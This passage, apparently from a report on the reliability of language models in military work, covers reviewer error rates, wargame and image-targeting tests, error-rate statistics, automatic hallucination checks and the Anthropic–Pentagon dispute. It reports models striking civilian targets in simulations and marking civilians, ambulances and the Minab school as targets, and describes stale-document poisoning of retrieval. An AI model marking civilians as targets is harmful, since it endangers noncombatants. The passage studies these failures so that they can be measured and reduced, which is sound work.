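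| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced group read the mammogram correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still got most of these mammograms wrong. They had the original image in front of them throughout, so access to the source was not enough to prevent the errors either.

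The argument about time is harder to settle. The doctors in Pakistan had training, reference works and more than 12 minutes a case, and bad advice still made them less accurate. They may have lost less accuracy than they would have in a rush, but the trial couldn't measure how much the extra time helped because every doctor had the same limit. More time is most likely to help when reviewers use it to check sources other than the model's output.

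In one respect, the experiments also make the reviewer's job easier than it would be in practice. In the experiments with doctors, between a fifth and a half of the suggestions or drafts were wrong. A professional who checks a good model's output may see one error in 50 items or in 1,000, and has to stay alert for months.

So professionals probably do better than volunteers, but the claim that they do well enough to be the main safeguard lacks support. There is little direct evidence either way for intelligence analysts. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in its field. An armed force could test its own analysts by planting errors in the software they normally use, at their normal workload. In March 2026, Defense One found little evidence that the Pentagon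 was monitoring how AI tools affected their users.

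## Tests of language models on military tasks

Human reviewers miss many errors, so an armed force also needs to know how many errors a model's output contains before anyone checks it. Few public tests measure this for military tasks. Some measure which targets a model chooses, but the choice doesn't show whether the information behind it was correct.

### Choosing targets in a simulated war

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had language models command six invented countries in an air war. In each run, one model played all six countries. A run lasted 14 turns, and each turn every country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets such as an airbase, five on civilian targets such as a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a power station, which serves both civilians and armed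 forces. Drinkall ran each of three models 30 times, ten times in each of three regional settings.

| Model | Runs with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

Each run allowed up to 252 actions (6 × 14 × 3), so even LLaMA-3.1 used less than 2% of them to attack civilian targets. The same behaviour looks far worse when counted by run, which is probably more useful to a commander because one strike on a hospital is enough to cause a disaster.

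Drinkall also gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian casualties, averaged from three real attacks. A bridge counts as 5, a hospital as 210 and a residential area of a city as 221. Across all the models, the average per strike on these targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Drinkall acknowledges that the set-up may have encouraged attacks, because half of the available actions were strikes. An aggressive model also faced five equally aggressive opponents, which could exaggerate the differences between models. The test included no human comparison, so the results don't show whether officers would have done better. All three models are also now old.

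The test measures judgement, not factual accuracy. The list labelled every target correctly, so a model that attacked the hospital had been given the correct label. A model that never chose a civilian target in Drinkall's game could still have chosen the school in Minab, because the database labelled the school as military.

### Marking targets and finding people

*Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, comes closer to the problem in Minab because the models it tested had to identify what was in images. Vals AI asked them to mark targets in mostly computer-generated drone images and in real satellite images of the area around the Minab school. Most of the models were willing to do so. In the drone images, they often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers.

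Many models also marked the school in Iran as a military target. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Vals AI tested 14 models with satellite images from 2024 and 2025, long after the fence between the school and the base went up. In 32 trials with a plainly worded task, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school 69% of the time, while three OpenAI models never marked it. When the task was worded differently, those three also marked it in some trials.

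These figures are not accuracy rates, and Vals AI states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy. To calculate an accuracy rate, a tester would need many sites with known uses and would count both the civilian buildings that a model marked and the military ones that it missed. The missed buildings matter because a model that marked nothing would also have a perfect record on the school. The wording of the task matters too, because a model asked to find targets may mark a building that it would have called a school if asked what the building was for. Still, an officer who planned to use a general-purpose model to check old target records would have good reason to test it first.

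Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a test of how accurately models can work out where 6,000 photographs were taken. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km. Its median error was lower than that of top players of a similar guessing game, but far too large for a strike.

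One photograph showed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, which Claude Mythos 5 located correctly. A more famous Stags Head in New Zealand misled two other models, one of which answered Wellington. The shared name caused this wrong-object error, although the misleading facts came from the models' training and not from their context windows.

In another test, models had to decide which social media accounts belonged to the same invented person. Anthropic scored the answers by combining precision P, the share of the model's links that are right, with recall R, the share of the true links that it finds:

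F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

A model with 90% precision and 60% recall scores 0.72, and so does a model with 60% precision and 90% recall. But one in ten of the first model's links is wrong, compared with four in ten of the second's. If an army used the links to choose targets, the share of links that pointed to the wrong person would be four times as large with the second model. The score is reasonable for comparing general ability, but someone choosing a model for targeting would need to see precision separately.

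Anthropic describes these results as suggestive, because a model wrote the social media posts and some of the phrasing was artificial. It also says that its tests of how well models find people concern large cities more than battlefields.

### Different answers to the same crisis

A single trial can mislead because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) gave five models an invented crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and asked what the president should do. They ran 20 simulations per model, collected 20 answers in each, and compared every pair of answers within a simulation.

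Their inconsistency score is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average of 0.08, and changing the meaning while keeping the wording similar gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning, and all five models scored above that. In one pair of answers, which scored 0.73, GPT-4 recommended withdrawing a destroyer for repairs and sending no more troops for now. In the other answer, it recommended spending $200 million to speed up automated defences and letting sailors use flares or sound cannons against the other side's maritime militia.

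Reducing the randomness in the models' word choice made their answers more alike, but the answers still differed in meaning. The researchers then removed the randomness for four of the models and reworded the question in 20 ways without changing its meaning. The answers still varied more than differences in their wording would explain. Two officers who describe the same crisis in their own words could therefore get different advice.

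When a question has one right answer, at least one of two conflicting answers must be wrong. But a crisis rarely has one right answer, so both of GPT-4's recommendations might be defensible. A model can also be consistent and wrong, as it would be if it always gave the *Alder*'s old position.

Newer models are more reliable than those from 2024 on many tasks, but they are still not fully consistent. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in Minab in about 22 of the plainly worded trials and left it unmarked in about 10, though differences between the images may explain some of that variation. A tester who ran only one trial would have had roughly a one in three chance of missing the problem.

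### Why military tests are scarce

Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue in *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* that the military has almost no suitable benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. By their count, the number of studies of benchmarks for language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2% concerned defence. Most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity rather than tasks such as planning an operation or combining intelligence reports.

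Jensen and Atalan's second complaint is that most benchmarks use clean data and clear questions, while officers work with incomplete reports about an enemy who is trying to deceive them. They want the armed forces to test models as they would test junior staff officers. They also propose "uplift" studies, in which staff do the same task with and without AI, and a shared collection of benchmarks that researchers keep up to date. Uplift studies would be especially useful for decision support, because they measure the errors that remain after people use the model's output.

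The 2% figure comes from a simple search of public research papers, so it would miss classified tests. CSIS also has an interest in the conclusion, since it proposes to develop the missing benchmarks itself. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* also finds that the Defense Department lacks standard, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended uses. According to *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and their tests of whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support.

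Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that the Pentagon relies on suppliers' benchmarks and can't test generative AI independently on the scale it needs. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's main office for operational testing by about half. Congress has since authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team for AI, but as of August 2026 the Pentagon had set up neither. Kane and Chaudhry also write that nobody can say how many of Maven's identifications of objects during the war with Iran were correct.

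### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a supplier runs a model on 300 test cases and finds no errors. The true error rate could be zero, but it could also be a little under 1%. Let p be the chance of an error in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without an error is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. A higher error rate would produce a clean run less than one time in 20. To find the limit, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

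n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The last column below shows what the limit would mean for a system that handles 1,000 items a day.

| Trials without an error | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |

A model with a true error rate of one in 10,000 will probably fail the last test, because it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without an error. A model with a true rate of one in 100,000 has a 74% chance. The supplier therefore needs either a model considerably better than the claimed rate or a longer test that allows a few errors. After one error, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so the supplier would need about 470 trials instead of 300 to show a rate below 1%.

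The public tests are far too small to support such claims. If a model had attacked no civilian targets in Drinkall's 30 runs, its true rate of runs with such an attack could still have been almost 10%. Three OpenAI models did not mark the school in Minab when the task was plainly worded, but after 32 trials the true rate of marking it could still be as high as about 9%.

The 9% limit applies only to the school in Minab, to that wording and to images like the ones Vals AI used. To estimate how often the models would mark schools in general, Vals AI would have to test many schools, because repeating one case 300 times can't replace testing 300 different ones. Repeating each case a few times is still useful for revealing inconsistency.

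A computer can easily run 30,000 trials, but if an officer needed an hour to write and check each realistic case, preparing them would take about 17 years of full-time work. Each result also applies only to one version of a model, with one set of instructions and one way of retrieving documents. Developers release new versions every few months, and testers would have to rerun the cases each time.

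### When the test differs from the war

Even 30,000 clean trials say little about cases that the test left out. Suppose a model never makes a mistake when ships have clearly different names but mixes up 5% of reports on ships with similar names. If all 30,000 test cases use clearly different names, the model passes, and the supplier can claim an error rate below 0.01%. The navy then sends the system to a crowded strait where 20% of reports concern ships with similar names. The error rate there is

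0.20 × 5% = 1%,

which is 100 times the supplier's limit, or ten errors a day on 1,000 reports. The calculation behind the limit was correct, but it assumed that reports in the strait would resemble those in the test.

A tester who measured error rates separately for reports with and without similar names could have predicted the 1%, as well as the rate for any other place where the share of similar names was known. So it's better to publish an error rate for each type of case than a single average. That doesn't help with types of case that nobody thought of, and in war an enemy has good reason to create them. If an enemy discovers that similar names confuse the system, it can give its ships similar names.

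Kane and Chaudhry give an example from before language models. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Patriot had been tested for decades and did one narrow job. An official inquiry later found that when the system's assumptions no longer held, its operators had no way to question its output. A language model that summarises any document an analyst gives it will be used in a much wider range of situations, and testers can cover a smaller share of them.

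### A test for context mixing

A military test would put every needed fact in the context window, as the general experiments on context mixing do. It could use pairs of files like the one on the *Alder* and the *Bronte*. The files in each pair would differ in only one detail, so a difference in the answers would suggest that this detail caused it.

| Type of pair | First file | Second file | Right answers |
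|---|---|---|---|
| Similar names | Reports on the *Alder* and the *Bronte* | The same reports, with the *Bronte* renamed the *Aldera* | The same, apart from the name |
| Changed orders | Follow the *Alder*, board the *Bronte* | The same orders, then a message that reverses them | The ship to board changes |
| Outdated entries | A recent register entry that names the *Alder*'s owner | The same entry, now two years old, and a newer notice of sale | The owner changes |

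The model should get credit for a pair of files only if both answers are right. A model that ignores every change of orders would be right about every first file and wrong about every second one, so it would score 50% if the tester counted files but 0% if the tester counted pairs.

Some test files should lack the information needed for a complete answer. If a file has the old register entry but no notice of sale, the best answer names the registered owner, gives the date of the entry and recommends a check. The tester should accept that answer but reject a flat statement that the company owns the ship.

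Each type of pair should appear in short and long files, with the key report in different places and the question worded in several ways. Shrivastava and colleagues produced their 20 versions by writing three forms of each point in the prompt and choosing among them at random. A program could do the same here, and could also change the names, positions and dates. It could mark the answers too, since most of them are just a ship or a company. This makes 30,000 pairs feasible. But pairs from the same few templates have much in common, so officers should also write a smaller set from archived intelligence files, where the right answer is known from later events.

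**Scoring by harm.** Drinkall's casualty values are a precedent for giving some errors more weight than others. For the naval files, officers and lawyers might agree before the test on penalties such as these:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Speed wrong by a knot | 1 |
| Former owner named as the present one | 10 |
| Wrong ship named for boarding | 100 |
| Wrong ship placed on a strike list | 1,000 |

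Suppose one model makes 20 errors in 1,000 pairs, all small errors in speed, and another makes four, one of which names the wrong ship for boarding. The first model has a penalty of 20 and the second has 103, so the second does about five times as much harm with a fifth as many errors. One serious error in 1,000 pairs could be bad luck, so the tester would need more pairs before choosing between the models.

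The penalties could also reflect how easily reviewers notice each type of error. If reviewers miss half of the mix-ups between similar names but only a tenth of the invented names, a mix-up is five times as likely as an invented name to go unnoticed. The scoring should also penalize needless refusals, or a model that always answered "unknown" would score best.

The penalties are judgements, and people will disagree about them. Drinkall warns that the casualty values rest on a few past attacks and that a single extreme case can distort them. The tester should therefore publish the number of errors of each type, so that others can apply their own penalties. An average penalty could hide one wrong ship on a strike list among many harmless answers, so the armed force should set a separate limit for the worst errors. If it will accept no more than one such error in 10,000, it needs to test the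 model on about 30,000 pairs where that error is possible, and the model must not make it once.

The trials should include the software that transcribes, translates and retrieves documents, since it can file a report under the wrong ship before the model receives it. The tester should keep the pairs secret, because the results would be worthless if a developer trained a model on them. Anthropic checked for a related problem in a test that used old public posts. It gave the models only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where they lived. None of the models did better than always guessing New York City, so they had probably not memorised the answers.

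Analysts should work through some of the same pairs with and without the system to show whether it improves their results. The force could then run the system for several months during exercises and real operations, without letting anyone act on its output, and compare its answers with what the staff later established. That would reveal some cases the test left out, such as a name that two ships really share or an order that changes three times in a night.

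## Automatic checks on a model's output

Software can prevent some errors while a model is writing and catch others before a person reads the draft. No single method prevents or catches every error in the briefing on the *Alder* and the *Bronte*, so it matters which methods a headquarters combines.

### Answering only when confident

A model that writes "unknown" when it lacks an answer avoids some hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues showed that most tests reward guessing, so developers have to encourage models to abstain. They can train the model by rewarding right answers, penalising wrong ones and giving no points for abstaining. Or they can leave the model unchanged and add a selector, a separate program that estimates how likely each answer is to be right and withholds the doubtful ones.

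Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried both on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, using factual questions without documents. Training the model brought no consistent gain, though they used only 504 questions. The selector did better than a simple filter based on the model's own confidence. On one set of trivia questions, their percentages work out as follows:

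| Per 1,000 questions | Simple filter | Selector |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 156 | 264 |
| Wrong answers | 46 | 45 |
| Withheld | 798 | 691 |

The selector released about 70% more right answers without releasing more wrong ones, but it still withheld most answers. On a second set of questions, a system that always abstained would have scored higher. An armed force would therefore need to tune a selector on the kind of questions it would use it for.

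Other models also withhold answers they could have given. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B abstained on every question where it should have, but also on 36% of the questions it was meant to answer. Two other models needlessly abstained on only 4% to 6%, while abstaining on more than 90% of the questions where they should have. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of all questions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that developers can adjust the balance between answering and abstaining by changing the size of the reward for abstaining.

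Leading models now make far fewer errors of this kind. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about half of all questions. On the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67, which implies that about 12% of its answers are wrong, although this version dropped some easy questions. When Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it still gives a wrong one more often than it abstains or gives a partial answer.

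In the two-ship briefing, abstention could stop the sentence about the *Alder*'s transmitter, because none of the six texts mentions one. It is much less likely to stop the sentence that puts the crates on the *Bronte*. The crates are mentioned in the context window, so that sentence may show no sign of uncertainty, like nearly all the wrong answers in Chattaraj and Raj's test.

### Asking again and comparing the answers

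A model that is guessing may guess differently the next time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test:

1. The model answers the same question ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Another program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
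3. The program computes the entropy, a measure of how widely the answers are spread over the groups.
4. If the entropy is above a chosen threshold, the program flags the answer.

If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Suppose a headquarters asks a model ten times about the *Alder*'s transmitter and gets four answers of "off", three of "on", two of "faulty" and one of "unknown". The entropy is high, at 1.85 bits. If all ten answers put the crates on the *Bronte*, the entropy is zero and the false sentence passes the check.

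Farquhar and colleagues say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. Its average AUROC across 30 combinations of models and tasks was 0.79, which means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 79% of the time, compared with 50% for a useless test. The method can also flag correct answers. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the program treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

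*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (Li, Dai and Li, 2026) found that Llama 3 8B gave the same output ten times in about 12% of its hallucinations. Training models to vary their wording also made their wrong answers vary more in meaning. For one model, this raised the detection score from 0.73 to 0.84 on one set of questions, but only from 0.72 to 0.74 on another. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone scored 0.60 on a different test, while a detector that combined it with 30 other measurements scored 0.82. Disagreement among a model's answers is therefore better used as one warning sign among several than as the only test.

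The main drawback is the time this takes. Ten answers need roughly ten times as much computing as one. For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims, had a model write questions about each claim, and collected three new answers to each question. A briefing with 20 claims and two questions per claim would need 120 extra answers. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a less accurate method that needs less computing because it reads the model's internal numbers, but suppliers of commercial models rarely give access to these. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computing needed by estimating the entropy statistically.

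### Linking each claim to a passage

A consistent error can still conflict with the documents, and a source check looks for that conflict. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested one on 14 models, which answered 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines:

1. The model writes each claim and copies out a passage to support it.
2. Ordinary code checks that the passage appears in the source word for word.
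3. A second model receives only the question, the claim and the passage, and judges whether the passage supports the claim fully, partly or not at all.

Claude Opus 5 gave word-for-word passages for 98% of its claims, but those passages fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. When a passage fell short, it usually supported part of the claim. In one example, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its passage gave the dose and not the week.

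Many of the unsupported claims were nonetheless based on the guidelines. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the same sections for better evidence, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. On their figures, the first check would have flagged 414 of its 658 claims, and 316 of those (76%) had full support in text that Opus 5 had already read. If three out of four alarms were needless, reviewers might soon ignore them all, so the software should search for a better passage before it raises an alarm. Most models also did better when instructed to quote support for every point.

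The second model need not be expensive. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight models as judges and found no significant difference between cheap and expensive ones in how accurately they judged whether a source supported a claim. A council of six models supplied the reference answers, so the comparison couldn't reveal an error that all six made.

In the two-ship briefing, a source check should flag the sentence about the transmitter, because no passage supports it. The claim about the crates is harder to check. If the model quotes only "long crates on its deck", the words match the patrol report exactly but could describe either ship. Similarly, a passage about missile parts doesn't show whether an aircraft or an anonymous account reported them. The software should therefore attach the ship, author and date to every passage instead of leaving the length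 of quotations to the model.

The sentence about the *Alder*'s former owner passes the check because the register entry fully supports it. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that a fully supported claim can rest on an outdated source.

### A separate context for each ship

A headquarters can prevent some mix-ups by never showing the model both ships at once. Software sorts the texts by ship, opens a new context window for each, has the model write each part separately and then joins the parts:

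| The *Alder*'s window | The *Bronte*'s window |
|---|---|
| Patrol aircraft's report | Anonymous post |
| Ship register | Harbour log |
| Watch order | Boarding order |

The model can no longer wrongly assign the crates to the *Bronte*, because the *Bronte*'s window doesn't mention them. It also can't mistake the boarding order for the *Alder*'s or attribute the missile rumour to the patrol aircraft. But it could still attribute the rumour to the harbour log, or report Monday's anchorage as Tuesday's, because those texts share a window.

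The evidence for this safeguard is good but indirect. In the experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o did clearly better on instructions in a fresh window than on the same instructions after an earlier conversation. Fresh contexts may help less with reviewing. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a model that reviewed its own work in the original conversation with the same model in a new session. The F1 scores were 27.1% and 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The two conditions also differed in whether the reviewer saw the original request.

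Using separate windows takes little extra computing, but the model can miss connections between the ships. An analyst who wants to know whether the two ships are working together needs both sets of reports, and a report of a meeting between them belongs in both windows. Sorting errors also become more dangerous, because if the software files the patrol report under the *Bronte* by mistake, the model may see nothing that contradicts it.

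### Fixed identifiers and copying by code

Names are a poor basis for sorting, because ships change them and share them. Most large merchant ships also have a seven-digit number that stays with the hull when the name or owner changes. Hospitals give patients numbers for the same reason. A drafting system could use such numbers as follows:

1. The database stores each fact under the ship's number, with its time and source.
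2. Where a name, position, time or source belongs in the text, the model writes only a reference, such as "latest position of ship 1".
3. Ordinary code looks up the reference and inserts the value.
4. The code rejects references that don't exist and any coordinates that the model typed itself.

Models often copy text accurately, but not always. In Zhang and colleagues' test, 99.5% of the passages Claude Opus 5 copied matched the source character for character, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.4 and 44.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Many mismatches were only formatting differences, but changing one digit of a coordinate, from 26.5 to 26.6 degrees north, moves the point by about 11 km. Code that copies the coordinate from a database doesn't make this mistake.

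The code takes the latest entry, so it would also replace Monday's anchorage with Tuesday's departure. The weakness is that the model may reference the wrong ship, and the code will then insert accurate coordinates for that ship. Comparing ship numbers can catch many of these errors. The patrol report has the *Alder*'s number and the false sentence about crates has the *Bronte*'s, so the code can block the sentence without interpreting its meaning.

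All this works only if someone attaches the right number to each report. An anonymous post may describe only "a freighter", and an analyst will have to work out which one. The problem of the *Alder*'s former owner also remains, because the code copies the name exactly as it appears in the register.

### Flags on old and conflicting records

Giving a model more documents can make it less accurate if some are out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which medical advice, law, software or platform rules had changed, and gave models genuine documents from before the change. One outdated document per question overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it.

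Telling the models to follow the document made this worse, raising the share of overturned answers from 30% to 66% for a Llama model and from 37% to 75% for a Qwen model. Instructions that keep a model close to its sources, though useful against hallucination, may therefore strengthen the effect of a stale record.

Dates alone helped little. In 50 of the cases, the researchers kept the old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid on one date and outdated on the other. The models rarely changed their answers. When the text stated when the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Printing the year beside the *Alder*'s owner may therefore make an officer suspicious without correcting the model's answer.

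*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) describes a database that stores such limits. Each fact has a start date, an end date and a link to the fact that replaced it, and an ordinary search returns only current facts. Without this information, a search by similarity can't tell versions apart. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that a question about a policy is roughly as similar to the version with "30 days" as to the one with "60 days". It cites a version-tracking system that answered 90% of questions correctly, against 58% for ordinary retrieval.

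Nobody reported the sale of the *Alder* to the register, so its entry has no end date. Software could still flag the entry for its age, but this would raise many false alarms. Flagging every ten-year-old entry would raise about 100 alerts for each error, assuming the invented figures used for military buildings.

If a notice of the sale reaches the headquarters, software can also look for the conflict. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) presents a system built to compare each new passage with similar ones from other files. A language model judges whether they contradict each other, and if they do, the system holds the new passage until a person decides. Maven's new flags for inconsistent intelligence may work similarly.

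In a test with deliberately altered documents, 95.1% of the pairs the system flagged were real conflicts, and it detected 78.7% of the conflicts that reached the judge. It referred 173 of 860 passages for a human decision, and only seven of those were false alarms. This cut the share of affected questions for which an altered passage reached the answering model from 85% to 18%. But the judge detected only 67.4% of real contradictions from Wikipedia.

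The errors the system missed would matter a great deal in a naval headquarters. In most of them, two passages differed in a single name or number, and the judge's explanation mentioned the difference but called it immaterial. The system also never compared passages from the same file, so it would not have compared Monday's and Tuesday's entries in the harbour log. Ordinary code works better for records with fixed fields, because it can flag any ship number listed with two different owners, which is always worth checking.

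### Review by a second model

A second model can read the draft together with the six texts and list the errors. In principle it could catch the invented transmitter and all four context-mixing errors, but not the mistake in the register.

Song tested such reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than two different models. A weaker outside model did no better than the original one.

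The hope behind a second checker is that it will catch what the first one misses. If each checker misses a share q of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

P(both miss) = q² + ρ × q(1 − q).

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors, or 100 in 1,000. If their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of errors get past both, or 10 in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, or 55 in 1,000.

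There is good evidence that different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another set the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different developers. Replacing both checkers with more accurate models may therefore make their errors less independent.

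Kim and colleagues also used some models to mark other models' answers. The marking models overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. A reviewing model that also reads the patrol report as a description of the *Bronte* will approve the false sentence about the crates.

The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong and doesn't show how often that happens, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured ρ directly. Nine models from seven families did tasks such as judging whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 across pairs, so 0.5 is higher than average but realistic. At 0.39, two checkers that each miss 10% of errors would both miss the same 4.5%.

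For a panel of k models, the number of independent votes that it is worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. The best single model did about as well as the panel or better. People often disagree about the sentences in this test, so the correlation could be different for clear-cut facts about ships.

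The more checkers a system uses, the more misleading it is to assume that their errors are independent. In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works through a case in which half of the answers are wrong at first and each checker misses 30% of errors. After five checks, 0.24% of the accepted answers would be wrong if the checkers' errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.3, 4.7% are wrong, about 20 times as many. Han recommends checkers that use different evidence or tools. For example, code that compares ship numbers can't misread a sentence the way two language models might.

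### Which errors get through, and at what cost

The table applies when the software attaches the ship, author and date to each passage and every report has the right ship number. "Maybe" means the result depends on how the model behaves or on what other records exist.

| Check | Invented transmitter | Crates on the wrong ship | Wrong ship to board | Rumour credited to the aircraft | Monday's anchorage | Former owner |
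|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Maybe | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |
| Repeated answers | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | No |
| Source check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Separate contexts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Identifiers and code | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record flags | No | No | No | No | Yes | Maybe |
| Second model | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe | No |

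Source checks, identifiers and record flags would be a good choice for a headquarters that could run only three checks, because together they cover every column and they rely on different evidence. Coverage is still weakest in the last column, because software can't flag a sale that no record mentions without also flagging many entries that are merely old.

Each added check also raises false alarms. Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements, 20 of them false, and three checks each catch 70% of the errors but wrongly flag 5% of the true statements. If the checks are independent, about 0.5 errors remain. With the correlation in Han's example, about two remain. The number of true statements flagged by at least one check is

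980 × (1 − 0.95³) ≈ 140.

At two minutes per alert, a person would need a little over five hours to check them all, compared with 33 hours to check all 1,000 statements. If nobody had that time and the software deleted whatever it flagged, each briefing of 20 statements would lose almost three true ones on average. One of them might be the statement that the *Bronte* has left the harbour.

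## The Anthropic dispute and the rules for military AI

Human review and automatic checks protect people only if someone confirms that they work before relying on them. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disputed partly who should decide when a model is reliable enough. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision, because it thought the model was too unreliable. It also refused to let Claude be used for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The two sides were still in court at the end of the year.

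### Anthropic's position

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, describes how the dispute began. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its limits on military use and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the limits but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

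Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. In January he wrote that the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise. In a public statement on 26 February, he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, from March, summarises the company's view that Claude is not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons.

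The objection to autonomous weapons therefore concerned present models, and good enough test results could in principle remove it. The objection to surveillance was partly different, because Anthropic also believed that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible.

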